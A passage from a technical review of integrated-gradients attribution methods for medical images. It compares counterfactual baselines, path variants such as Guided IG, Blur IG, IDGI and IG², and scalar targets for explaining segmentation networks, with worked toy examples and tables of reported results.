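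Training the diffusion model took between 11 and 41 hours per dataset on a single graphics card, and training the VAE took between 28 and 65 minutes. After training, producing one counterfactual took at most about 2.5 seconds on average. For 50 counterfactuals, the diffusion model needed up to 32 seconds, whereas the VAE needed almost no extra time because it searches for a code only once and then varies it. Geiger and colleagues consider the training time acceptable in medicine because training happens only once. All their images are two-dimensional, and generators for whole 3D scans would presumably take much longer to train.

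The scores measure agreement with annotators' masks, so they show that the maps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful to the model. The justification for using masks is that deletion tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness, proved unreliable on these images. Masks are a further problem in manometry, because a mask around a missing contraction records where an annotator thinks the wave should have been.

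### medXGAN and the path through latent space

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) had already used a generated healthy image as a baseline. Its generator $G$ builds an image from two latent codes, $z_1$ for the anatomy and $z_2$ for the disease. The generator competes during training with a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the classifier to be explained, with its weights fixed, checks that each image belongs to the intended class. Setting $z_2 = 0$ always means "healthy", so the same $z_1$ can produce a healthy and a diseased version of one patient.

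To explain a real scan, they first search for the codes that reproduce both its pixels and its class score. They then set $z_2$ to zero to obtain the baseline, and move back to the diseased version by scaling $z_2$ up gradually:

$$\mathrm{LIG}_i = \big[ G_i(z_1, z_2) - G_i(z_1, 0) \big] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(G(z_1, \alpha z_2)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Dravid and colleagues integrate gradients along a path through latent space, a method they call latent integrated gradients. Along this path the tumour can grow or change shape instead of fading in, as it would on a straight path in pixel space, so the intermediate images should look more plausible. They found that the probability of disease rose steadily along the path.

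However, the formula doesn't satisfy completeness, because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its total change, which is only correct if every pixel changes at a constant rate. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$ and the generated images follow the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The gradients average ⅓ and ½, so the formula gives a total of ⅚, although the score rises by 1. Weighting each gradient by the pixel's rate of change, as in the general path formula, would give ⅓ and ⅔, which sum to 1.

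On brain scans, latent integrated gradients gave non-zero attribution to 21% as many pixels as the ordinary method with a black baseline. Dravid and colleagues interpret this as better localisation, but the number doesn't show whether the remaining pixels are the right ones. A black baseline also almost always produces a high count, because nearly every non-black pixel gets at least a tiny attribution.

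A more basic problem is that the map explains the generator's reconstruction, not the patient's scan. When a scan was unusual, for example heavily zoomed in, the reconstruction lost much of the detail. The generated images are also easier to classify than real ones. The brain classifier correctly classified 85.2% of real scans and assigned 99.2% of the generated ones to the intended class. The generator may therefore exaggerate whatever features the classifier relies on.

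Geiger and colleagues tested a version of this method with their VAE and report out-of-mask shares of 0.80 for manometry, 0.96 for chest X-rays and 0.84 for brain scans. Their version blends the reconstruction and the counterfactual pixel by pixel, so it follows a straight path in pixel space and doesn't test the latent path. Explaining the reconstruction also made the results worse, since the same VAE baseline with the real scan as the endpoint gave lower shares of 0.72, 0.88 and 0.61.

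Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, make such baselines easier to find. They search for a direction in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model with a compact code for an image's content. The search uses only one image and the classifier's outputs, and training the autoencoder does not require access to the classifier's internals either. Moving other images along the same direction also tends to change their predicted class. Sobieski and Biecek combine these directions with latent integrated gradients and demonstrate the approach on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

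### Average healthy brains and black volumes

In dementia research, a simpler baseline is the mean scan of people without cognitive impairment. Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*, used it to explain a network that separates Alzheimer's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia and normal cognition. Both diseases shrink parts of the brain, so the evidence is again missing tissue. The fluid that fills the gap is dark on the kind of MRI scan they used, so a black baseline would give it little attribution.

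Averaged over correctly classified patients, the maps highlighted regions that clinicians associate with each disease: the hippocampus for Alzheimer's disease, and the insula and frontal lobe for frontotemporal dementia. But even after smoothing and thresholding the average maps for display, the researchers call the attributions "somewhat dispersed" and a rather general indication of important regions. They suspect that the way they trained the network may be responsible. The baseline may also contribute, since a patient's brain differs from the average brain in many ways unrelated to dementia.

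A mean scan makes most sense as a baseline when all the scans share the same position and scale. Gryshchuk and colleagues aligned theirs to a standard brain template but did not match individual folds. In Geiger and colleagues' experiments on brain tumours, the mean healthy image did much worse than a baseline of zeros (0.83 against 0.65). This result may not hold for dementia, where the changes are spread out and the scans are aligned.

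Many medical studies still use a black image as the baseline. *Classification and Visualization of Chemotherapy-Induced Cognitive Impairment in Volumetric Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses an all-zero brain volume and cites the 2017 advice that the model's score for the baseline should be close to zero. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* (2025) also uses a volume of zeros for structural MRI, which it calls neutral, but uses random noise for the genetic data.

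In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) used uniform noise as the baseline for photographs of skin lesions, which are often darker than the surrounding skin. Some of their attribution maps still highlighted hairs and dark artefacts, even after they trained the network to resist adversarial images.

In *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, Jiménez-Farfán, Constantine-Macias and colleagues (July 2026) again used a black volume as the baseline, in a study of apathy and impulse control disorders in 364 patients with Parkinson's disease. Black is easier to defend here than for an ordinary scan because they first ran an edge filter over the images. A value of zero in the filtered image means that the brightness doesn't change at that point, so a black volume is an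 image without edges.

The attribution maps were still noisy. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues averaged squared attributions over five noisy copies of each scan, but dense noise remained. They then kept only values above the 90th percentile and smoothed the result. Squaring removes the signs of the attributions, so completeness no longer holds. None of these steps can recover evidence in smooth tissue, because the filtered scan and the baseline are both black there.

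## Methods that change the path or average the maps

Several methods change one part of the integrated gradients calculation to get a cleaner map. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, and XRAI ranks whole regions instead of single pixels. Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients replace the straight path, while IDGI keeps the path and divides up each change in score differently. A map can look cleaner because it has lost evidence, so it matters what each method removes.

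### Averaging over noisy copies

Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017. Combined with integrated gradients, it takes three steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Compute an integrated-gradients map for each copy, always from the same baseline.
3. Average the maps pixel by pixel.

In symbols,

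$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

When integrated gradients maps are averaged over noisy copies of an image, the attributions add up to the average score of the copies minus the score of the baseline. If the noise lowers a network's score for a lesion from 0.95 to an average of 0.7, the map explains the score of 0.7 instead of 0.95. With 50 copies and 200 steps per path, one averaged map requires computing 10,000 gradients.

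Averaging works well against fine ripples in the score. Suppose a class score includes the term $0.05 \sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$, which never changes the score by more than 0.05. On the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ the term is always zero, but its slope across the path is steep, so integrated gradients gives the two pixels attributions of 5 and −5. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves the copies onto other parts of the ripple, where the slope is positive in some places and negative in others, so the average attributions shrink to about 0.44 and −0.44.

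It doesn't help when the slope across the path is the same over a wide area. For the two-pixel function from the discussion of noise,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(x_1 - x_2),$$

integrated gradients gave $(6, -5)$. Averaging over many copies with the same amount of noise gives $(6.1, -5)$.

### Ranking regions instead of pixels

XRAI relies on sums of attributions, which can be more reliable than the individual values. In the two-pixel test scores that Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed for their 2019 paper, one pixel sometimes got zero attribution, but the two attributions always added up to 1. The method works as follows:

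1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour. Do this six times with settings from fine to coarse, so that the segments overlap. Drop segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widen the others by 5 pixels, so that they include their own edges.
2. Compute integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline and combine the maps.
3. Start with an empty mask. For each segment, average the attributions of the pixels that are not yet in the mask, and add the segment with the highest average.
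4. Repeat step 3 until the mask covers the image or no segments are left. The order in which the segments entered the mask is their ranking.

If a segment contains both pixels of the function $F$, their attributions of 6 and −5 add up to 1, which is the actual change in score. Sideways slopes therefore cancel within a segment, but so do real differences between pixels. In the retinal map from 2017, the lesions' rims were positive and their interiors negative, so a segment covering a whole lesion would show only their sum. XRAI also returns a ranking of regions, which doesn't show how much of the score each pixel accounts for.

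On ImageNet photographs, XRAI matched the objects' outlines better than integrated gradients did with the same two baselines (AUC-ROC of 0.836, compared with 0.729). Segments tend to follow the outlines of objects, so this score may rise even when the attributions are only roughly in the right place. Kapishnikov and colleagues also ran a test that restores the top-ranked parts of a blurred photograph. XRAI scored 0.749 on ResNet50 and 0.720 on Inception, while integrated gradients scored 0.575 and 0.601. Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, scored about the same as XRAI (0.760 and 0.703).

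The restoration test compares methods at the same compressed file size, not at the same number of restored pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because counting pixels would penalise methods that mark connected regions. The choice is reasonable, but it helps XRAI, which is one of those methods.

Widening the segments could be a problem for small lesions. The segment for a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels grows from 25 pixels to as many as 225, and a smaller lesion has no segment of its own.

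### From a blurred image to a sharp one

Shawn Xu, Subhashini Venugopalan and Mukund Sundararajan proposed Blur Integrated Gradients in 2020. The path starts at a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually removes the blur. If $L(\sigma)$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\int_{\sigma_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\sigma))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{dL_i(\sigma)}{d\sigma}\, d\sigma .$$

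To compute integrated gradients along a blur path, the user creates a series of images with less and less blur, takes the gradient at each, and multiplies it by the change in the pixel's value from one image to the next. Every image on this path is the photograph out of focus, whereas the straight path from a blurred baseline shows a faint sharp image on top of a blurred one. The user still has to choose the maximum blur, but not a baseline image.

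The path depends only on the image, so the method keeps linearity, implementation invariance and sensitivity (b), and satisfies completeness relative to the most blurred image. But the path isn't monotone. For example, a mid-grey pixel between two white ones on a dark background is nearly as dark as the background under heavy blur. As the blur decreases, its white neighbours make it brighter than mid-grey, and it returns to mid-grey in the sharp image. The method can also violate symmetry, because two pixels that start and end at the same values may have different neighbours and so take different values in between.

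### Letting the gradients choose the path

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed Guided Integrated Gradients to avoid collecting large gradients that have little to do with the change in score. Ideally, they would choose the path that minimises

$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left| \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha} \right| d\alpha,$$

which adds up all contributions without letting positive and negative ones cancel. Finding this path would require knowing the network's output for every possible image, so they use a rule that looks only one step ahead:

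1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move these pixels towards their final values until the total remaining distance has shrunk by one step's share. If they all arrive sooner, select the next 10%.
4. Add to each moved pixel's attribution its gradient times the distance it moved.
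5. Compute the gradient at the new image and repeat from step 2 until every pixel has arrived.

With the same number of steps, this needs about as many gradient computations as the straight path. However, each image on the path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so a graphics card can't process the path for a single scan in parallel.

For the function $F$, the gradient at the baseline $(0, 0)$ is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first. The gradient for $x_2$ is $-10x_1$, which stays at 0 while $x_1$ is 0, so this pixel rises to 1 without changing the score. Then $x_1$ rises alone and receives the whole change in score, so the attributions are $(1, 0)$ instead of $(6, -5)$. The quantity that the method is designed to minimise falls from 11 to 5.05.

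The guided map assigns zero to $x_2$, although the score depends strongly on it. Since $F(1, 0) = 11$, setting $x_2$ back to 0 in the final image would raise the score from 1 to 11. The map still looks like a better explanation of why the score rose from 0 to 1, because the large attributions of opposite sign are gone. The rule moves a pixel while its gradient is small, so when two pixels interact, the one that moves later tends to get most of the attribution. Some of the sparseness of guided maps therefore comes from this rule rather than from the network.

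The guided path also depends on which endpoint is the baseline. With $(1, 1)$ as the baseline and $(0, 0)$ as the input, the straight path gives $(-6, 5)$, the original attributions with their signs reversed. The guided path gives $(-11, 10)$, because $x_2$ again moves first, but moving it from 1 to 0 now raises the score to 11.

The attributions can also depend on whether a step lands exactly on the point $(0, 0.1)$, where both gradients of $F$ are zero. If one does, the rule as Kapishnikov and colleagues define it moves both pixels, and their absolute gradients then remain equal until $x_2$ reaches its final value. The attributions become $(5.05, -4.05)$, close to those of the straight path. If the calculation steps over this point, they are $(1, 0)$.

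### Anchors

A guided path can stray far from the straight path and pass through images that look nothing like the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, which are points on the straight path that the guided path must pass through. With $K$ anchors, they divide the straight path into $K + 1$ equal segments, apply the guided rule to each, and add up the attributions. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

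In the two-pixel example, an anchor at $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes the attributions from $(1, 0)$ to $(4.3, -3.3)$. Pixel $x_1$ is already half bright when the second segment begins, so brightening $x_2$ now lowers the score. With 20 anchors, the attributions are about $(5.8, -4.8)$, and most of the guided rule's effect is gone.

With or without anchors, Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms of 2017 except linearity.

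### The 2021 results on photographs and retinas

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the methods by AUC-ROC, using a black baseline and 200 steps for methods that needed them. They tested the methods on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs per network, 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 retinal photographs, the last with a network that detects diabetic retinopathy.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina |
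|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| SmoothGrad with guided, 20 anchors | 0.795 | 0.685 | 0.645 |
| XRAI with integrated gradients | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
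| XRAI with guided, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.630 |
| XRAI with guided, 20 anchors | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.831 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

On photographs, SmoothGrad and the unanchored guided path both improved on the plain method, SmoothGrad by more. Adding the unanchored guided path to SmoothGrad made almost no difference on Inception (0.776 against 0.773). Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the two probably reduce the same sources of noise. The two-pixel function is an exception, since smoothing leaves its attributions almost unchanged.

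On the retinal images, the same two changes made the maps much worse. The unanchored guided path scored 0.619 and SmoothGrad 0.637, both below the 0.643 scored by an edge detector that does not use the network. With 20 anchors, the guided path scored 0.863, slightly better than the plain method. This gain is small for a sample of 165 images, and the paper gives no error margins.

Kapishnikov and colleagues remark that smoothing seems a poor strategy for retinal images, where sparser attributions may be preferable. This could explain the result for SmoothGrad, since noise can hide a lesion only a few pixels wide. It doesn't explain why the unanchored guided path failed, because that path tends to produce sparse maps. The path may have strayed too far from realistic images, which would also explain why anchors helped. On photographs, however, leaving out the anchors did no harm in this test.

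Changing the baseline also had opposite effects on the two kinds of image.

| Method and images | Black | Black and white | Two random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ImageNet | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Plain, retina | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Guided without anchors, ImageNet | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Guided without anchors, retina | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Guided with 20 anchors, ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
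| Guided with 20 anchors, retina | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

For all three methods, adding a white baseline or using random baselines improved the maps of ImageNet photographs but worsened those of retinas. With random baselines, the unanchored guided path was hardly better than chance on retinas. Kapishnikov and colleagues' claim that their method performs well with any baseline was true only for the photographs. A setting tuned on ImageNet may therefore be wrong for medical images.

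The guided path also did better in the 2021 test with closed paths. Its mean squared error was $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ on MobileNet, $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ on Inception and $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ on ResNet, between a fifth and two sevenths of the straight path's error.

However, a method that avoids large gradients produces smaller attributions, and so smaller squared errors, whether or not it distributes them correctly. Guided segments can also produce larger errors than straight ones. For $F$, the closed path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, then to $(1, 0)$ and back to $(0, 0)$ leaves attributions of −5 and 5 with straight segments, and −10 and 10 with guided segments.

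### Dividing up each step differently

*IDGI* leaves the path alone. At each step, it uses only the direction of the gradient $g$ and the actual change in score $d$ from one image to the next. Pixel $i$ gets

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\; d .$$

At the midpoint of the straight path, the gradient of $F$ is $(6, -5)$. Its squared components are 36 and 25, so $x_1$ gets 59% of that step's change in score and $x_2$ gets 41%. The attributions at each step add up to $d$ by construction.

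Because this formula squares the gradient, it removes the gradient's sign, and all pixels get attributions of the same sign at each step. A pixel that counts against the class looks the same as one that supports it, and negative values can appear only when the score falls along the path. The completeness check also becomes useless for choosing the number of steps, because the attributions sum to the correct total even with a single step.

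IDGI also drops the factor $x_i - x_i'$, so a black pixel can get attribution even when the baseline is black. For the score $x_2(1 - x_1)$ at the input $(0, 1)$, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the dark pixel zero, while IDGI gives it 0.21 and the bright pixel 0.79. But using a healthy counterfactual image as the baseline no longer guarantees that unchanged tissue gets zero attribution, because IDGI gives some attribution to any pixel with a non-zero gradient.

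IDGI satisfies completeness but not linearity. It keeps sensitivity (b), implementation invariance and symmetry if the underlying method has them. For sensitivity (a), the paper also requires that the score only rise or only fall along the path.

*IDGI* compares the methods on 11 ImageNet networks. The table below shows the number of networks on which each method beat ordinary integrated gradients, excluding ties. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

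| Test | Guided | Blur | IDGI on the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the annotated region, AUC-ROC | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Agreement with the annotated region, F1 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Inserting top-ranked pixels into a black image | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Restoring a blurred image, by compressed file size | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Restoring a blurred image, by similarity to the original | 11 | 5 | 11 |

The last two rows use the same altered images and the same class probabilities. They differ only in how they measure the amount of the image restored, yet guided integrated gradients goes from winning on one network to winning on all of them. Blur Integrated Gradients loses on every network when the test starts from a black image, which is unsurprising because the other two methods use a black baseline. The differences between these paths are too small or too dependent on the test to support a general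 ranking.

The later comparison also makes the 2021 results look less certain. Kapishnikov and colleagues reported that the unanchored guided path raised the AUC-ROC on MobileNet from 0.629 to 0.705. In the later comparison, which used the guided method's default settings and only correctly classified photographs, it rose from 0.677 to 0.695.

IDGI's advantage is larger and appears in every test. On the straight path, it raised the AUC-ROC from 0.652–0.709 to 0.755–0.825. It also improved the guided and blurred paths, but with IDGI the straight path had the highest AUC-ROC of the three on every network. Like the noise measurements by Myana, Jha and Wu, this suggests that how a method divides up each change in score matters more than the path it takes. However, all these images were photographs, and a map that agrees with an annotated object isn't necessarily faithful to the network.

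### Choosing the baseline and the path together

Guided paths still need someone to choose a baseline. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) derives both the baseline and the path from the network. It takes a reference image from another class and changes the input step by step to bring the network's representation of it, usually in the second-to-last layer, closer to that of the reference. Each step follows the gradient of the squared distance between the two representations, rescaled to a standard length. The last image in the series becomes the baseline, and the series in reverse becomes the path.

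At each step, a pixel's attribution is the product of two gradients, one measuring how the pixel affects the class score and the other how it affects the distance to the reference. A pixel therefore needs to affect both to get a large attribution. The path should avoid saturated stretches because every step is meant to change how the network represents the image.

IG² is a path method, so it satisfies completeness up to numerical error, but Kim and colleagues point out that path methods don't automatically preserve symmetry. The search resembles the way people construct adversarial images. It looks for a limited change that moves the network's representation, and nothing ensures that the result looks like a real image. Zhuo and Ge report that IG² gives better attributions than competing methods on datasets including ImageNet, handwritten digits, faces and silicon wafer defects.

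### Adding the coarse structure first

Kim and colleagues build their spectral path with singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between input and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. The path adds the strongest patterns first and doesn't depend on the network's gradients. In a photograph, the strongest patterns mostly contain the large shapes, and the weakest contain fine texture and noise.

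An overlap setting $\omega$ controls how strictly it follows this order. Pattern $i$ starts to appear at

$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and is complete at $s_i + \omega$. With the recommended $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4 of the way along the path, one with half its strength between 0.3 and 0.7, and the very weakest between 0.6 and 1. At $\omega = 1$, all patterns grow together and the path is straight. The decomposition takes little extra time, and the images on the path are known in advance, so a graphics card can process them in parallel.

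The method satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. It also satisfies linearity, because the path is the same for every network. Kim and colleagues also prove a geometric form of symmetry, in which if a network gives an image and its mirror image the same score, their attribution maps are mirror images of each other.

This property differs from the symmetry axiom of 2017, which the spectral path can violate. Take an image of four pixels with a black baseline, where the bottom right pixel is black and the other three are white. Suppose the score is the product of the top two pixels, and the patterns appear strictly one after the other. Once the strongest pattern has appeared, the top left pixel has a value of 1.17 and the top right one 0.72. Over the whole path, the top left pixel gets an attribution of 0.28 and the top right one gets 0.72. The axiom requires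 these attributions to be equal, because the score treats the two pixels identically and their values are equal at both ends of the path.

The bottom right pixel is black in both the baseline and the image, but its value rises to 0.45 and then falls back to 0, so the path isn't monotone. The pixel can pick up attribution along the way, which may reduce the blindness to black pixels. Sensitivity (a) still holds, because when only one pixel differs from the baseline, only that pixel changes along the path.

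Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better scores than earlier path methods on several image datasets. They recommend the method mainly for natural images, where strong patterns tend to correspond to meaningful shapes. In a medical scan, the strongest patterns may represent the ribs or skull, while a small lesion may appear only in the weak ones.

### Altered paths on medical images

Geiger and colleagues tested Guided Integrated Gradients and IG² on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans. Neither improved on ordinary integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. The table gives the out-of-mask share (lower is better) and PR-AUC (higher is better).

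| Method | Manometry, share | PR-AUC | Chest X-ray, share | PR-AUC | Brain MRI, share | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, zeros | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Guided | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| IG² | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.07 |

The guided method's mean scores match the plain method's to every printed digit, including the three mean squared errors omitted from the table. This is surprising, because the two usually produce visibly different maps. On the retinal images of 2021, their scores differed even with 40 anchors, with an AUC-ROC of 0.865 against 0.833.

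The supplement doesn't explain the match. It describes how Geiger and colleagues implemented latent integrated gradients but gives no baseline, number of steps or number of anchors for the guided method. The match could come from using very many anchors, which would make the two methods nearly equivalent, or from an error in the code or the table. Two of the standard errors for chest X-rays differ in the last digit, so the rows are not exact copies. Until someone repeats the comparison with documented settings, it is weak evidence about guided paths in medicine.

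IG² did worse than the plain method on all nine measures. The difference was largest on brain scans, where the out-of-mask share rose from 0.65 to 0.91. Its search may have found small changes all over the image that shift the network's representation without removing the tumour, but missing settings make this result hard to interpret too. Keeping the straight path and using a healthy counterfactual image as the baseline worked better.

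## Explaining the output of a segmentation network

For a classifier, the obvious number to explain is the score of the highest-scoring class, which Sundararajan and colleagues used. A segmentation network has no such single score. Explaining each output separately would produce 82,944 maps per tissue for a brain slice of 288 by 288 pixels. In 3D, even one map per label is hard to survey. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scan with 512 voxels (3D pixels) along each side and 17 labels, which would have more than two billion attributions.

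### The scalar target

A scalar target combines these outputs into one number, and the usual choices answer different questions.

| Scalar target | What the map explains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel's class score | Why this pixel got its label | The pixel may not be typical of the organ |
| Sum or mean over the predicted region | What supports the region the network marked | Leaves out tissue the network missed |
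| Sum or mean over the annotated region | What supports the label where annotators marked the organ | Needs a ground-truth mask and leaves out false positives |
| Sum or mean over an error region | Why the network mislabelled these pixels | Needs a ground-truth mask |
| Sum over the whole output | What raises the total amount of the class | Mixes correct and wrong pixels |

The predicted region is a convenient default because it needs no annotation. Captum, a library of attribution methods, sums the scores of all pixels that the network assigns to a class, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues do the same with logits. But if the network misses an organ completely, there is no predicted region and so no map. A DEEL-AI library has functions for choosing the class and zone to explain, and its documentation advises applying them to each image separately.

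Taking the mean instead of the sum divides every attribution by the number of pixels, so the attribution map looks the same. But the mean makes it easier to compare a small organ with a large one.

The Dice score, which measures the overlap between two masks on a scale from 0 to 1, does not work as a target for gradients. A mask changes only when a pixel switches labels, and the gradient is zero between switches. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* can use Dice because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by comparing outputs, without gradients.

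That paper also defines a score for false positives. With whole organs as the units, the score's map looked roughly like an inverted version of the maps for correct predictions. The formula counts only voxels that the network adds after part of the scan is removed, so it can't explain false positives that were already in the original segmentation. For those, the target has to be an error region taken from the annotation.

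### Why the region must stay fixed

Let $F_j$ be the class score at output pixel $j$ and $R$ the chosen region. By linearity, the map for the region is the sum of its pixels' maps:

$$F_R(x) = \sum_{j \in R} F_j(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{IG}_i(x; F_R) = \sum_{j \in R} \mathrm{IG}_i(x; F_j).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is the same for every output. Backpropagation from $F_R$ returns the summed gradient in one pass, so a map for 10,000 output pixels takes about as long as a map for one.

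The sum can hide effects that the separate maps would show. If an input pixel gets an attribution of 0.5 for one output and −0.5 for another, the two cancel in the sum for the region.

The derivation also requires $R$ to stay the same along the path. The network's mask for a very dim image will differ from its mask for the full scan and may be empty. Suppose a pixel's probability rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the path, but the target counts the pixel only while its probability is above 0.5. The target jumps from 0 to 0.5 halfway along, then climbs to 1. Integrating the gradient includes the climb but not the jump, so the attributions add up to 0.5 although the target rose by 1. If $R$ is fixed, they add up to 1. Captum's example code therefore keeps the mask predicted for the original image.

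### A strip of five pixels

For example, a strip of five pixels might have the values (0, 1, 4, 1, 0), and a toy network might output, at each pixel, the sum of that pixel and its direct neighbours. The outputs are then (1, 5, 6, 5, 1). With a baseline of zeros, each pixel's attribution for the sum of a chosen set of outputs is its value multiplied by the number of those outputs it feeds into.

| Scalar target | Value | Attributions | Share outside the middle pixel |
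|---|---|---|---|
| Middle output | 6 | (0, 1, 4, 1, 0) | 33% |
| Three middle outputs | 16 | (0, 2, 12, 2, 0) | 25% |
| Second and fourth outputs | 10 | (0, 1, 8, 1, 0) | 20% |
| All five outputs | 18 | (0, 3, 12, 3, 0) | 33% |

If annotators marked only the middle pixel as the organ, a third of the attribution for the middle output lies outside the mask. None of that third is noise, because setting either neighbour to zero lowers the output by exactly 1. The network is linear, so there is no saturation or numerical error.

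Suppose the network labels every pixel with an output of at least 5 as organ. The second and fourth pixels are false positives. The map for this error region puts 80% of the attribution on the middle pixel, inside the true organ. This is the correct explanation, because the organ's high value raises its neighbours' outputs. A map that explains a mistake can therefore have a low out-of-mask share.

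The out-of-mask share also depends on the baseline. If every baseline pixel is 1 instead of 0, the middle output rises from 3 at the baseline to 6 at the image, and the attributions are (0, 0, 3, 0, 0). The share drops from a third to zero, although the network and the image are unchanged.

### What "unrelated to the class" means

A segmentation network has to use the surroundings of a pixel, because the brightness of a single pixel rarely identifies an organ. Attribution outside the mask may therefore reflect a real influence on the output rather than noise. It may come from a neighbouring organ that helps to locate the target, or from a shortcut, such as the scanner table, if the network uses the table to estimate position in the body.

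The word "outside" is also ambiguous. If the scalar target is one pixel of a rib, attribution further along the same rib is outside the target's region but inside the mask for ribs. Studies that report the share of attribution outside a region should therefore state which region they used.

The network's design limits how far attribution can spread. Each output depends only on a window of the input, its receptive field, and the gradient and attribution are exactly zero outside it. In the strip, the receptive field is three pixels wide. Applying the same sum twice widens it to five. The middle output becomes 16, with attributions (0, 2, 12, 2, 0), the same map as for the sum of the three middle outputs of the one-layer network. In a network with attention across the whole image, the receptive field can cover the entire input.

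The U-Net, the standard design for medical segmentation, combines wide and narrow receptive fields. Its encoder shrinks the image step by step, so that each deep feature covers a large area, and its decoder enlarges the result again. Skip connections carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. A simple version for the strip adds the pixel's own value (the skip connection) to the average of all five pixels (the deep route). The middle output is then 4 + 1.2 = 5.2, with attributions (0, 0.2, 4.8, 0.2, 0). The attributions spread out more as the deep route gets stronger relative to the skip connection.

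Integrated gradients with respect to the input covers both routes, whereas a map computed from one hidden layer may miss one of them. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) applied several Grad-CAM-type methods to a U-Net that finds the tips of cracks in metal. The maps differed considerably between methods, and within one method they changed with the choice of layers and score. They hypothesise that skip connections make the features more complex and less localised.

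### Large scans in patches

3D scans are often too large to process at once, so segmentation software runs the network on overlapping patches. nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, averages the patches' logits, giving more weight to voxels near the centre of a patch. Since the weights are fixed, linearity applies again, and the attribution map for an averaged logit is the same weighted average of the patches' maps.

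A voxel can influence an output only if some patch contains both. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their network on patches of 96 voxels per side, with 1.5 mm voxels. If they used the same patch size for inference, voxels more than about 14 cm from the output along any axis can't receive attribution. The absence of attribution beyond that distance is due to the patch size and isn't evidence about anatomy.

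The limit also saves time. If a scan has 100 patches and the path has 50 steps, a map for the whole scan takes 5,000 forward and backward passes, while a map for a region that only eight patches touch takes 400. *Efficient KernelSHAP* similarly restricts its calculation to a box around the region, enlarged by, for example, half a patch width. A voxel at the edge of a patch can depend on voxels almost a full patch width away, but the averaging gives these edges little weight.

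Gradients may also be hard to obtain from finished medical software. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used their own network instead of the original TotalSegmentator, which segments organs in CT scans, partly because TotalSegmentator's programming interface makes gradients difficult to compute.

### A baseline for a normal organ

A healthy counterfactual image is a natural comparison for a scan with a tumour. For a normal heart or aorta, there is no comparable scan with the structure missing, because people cannot live without either. Surgeons sometimes remove the spleen or thyroid, so scans without these organs exist, but the operation and the illness that led to it may also have changed the surrounding tissue.

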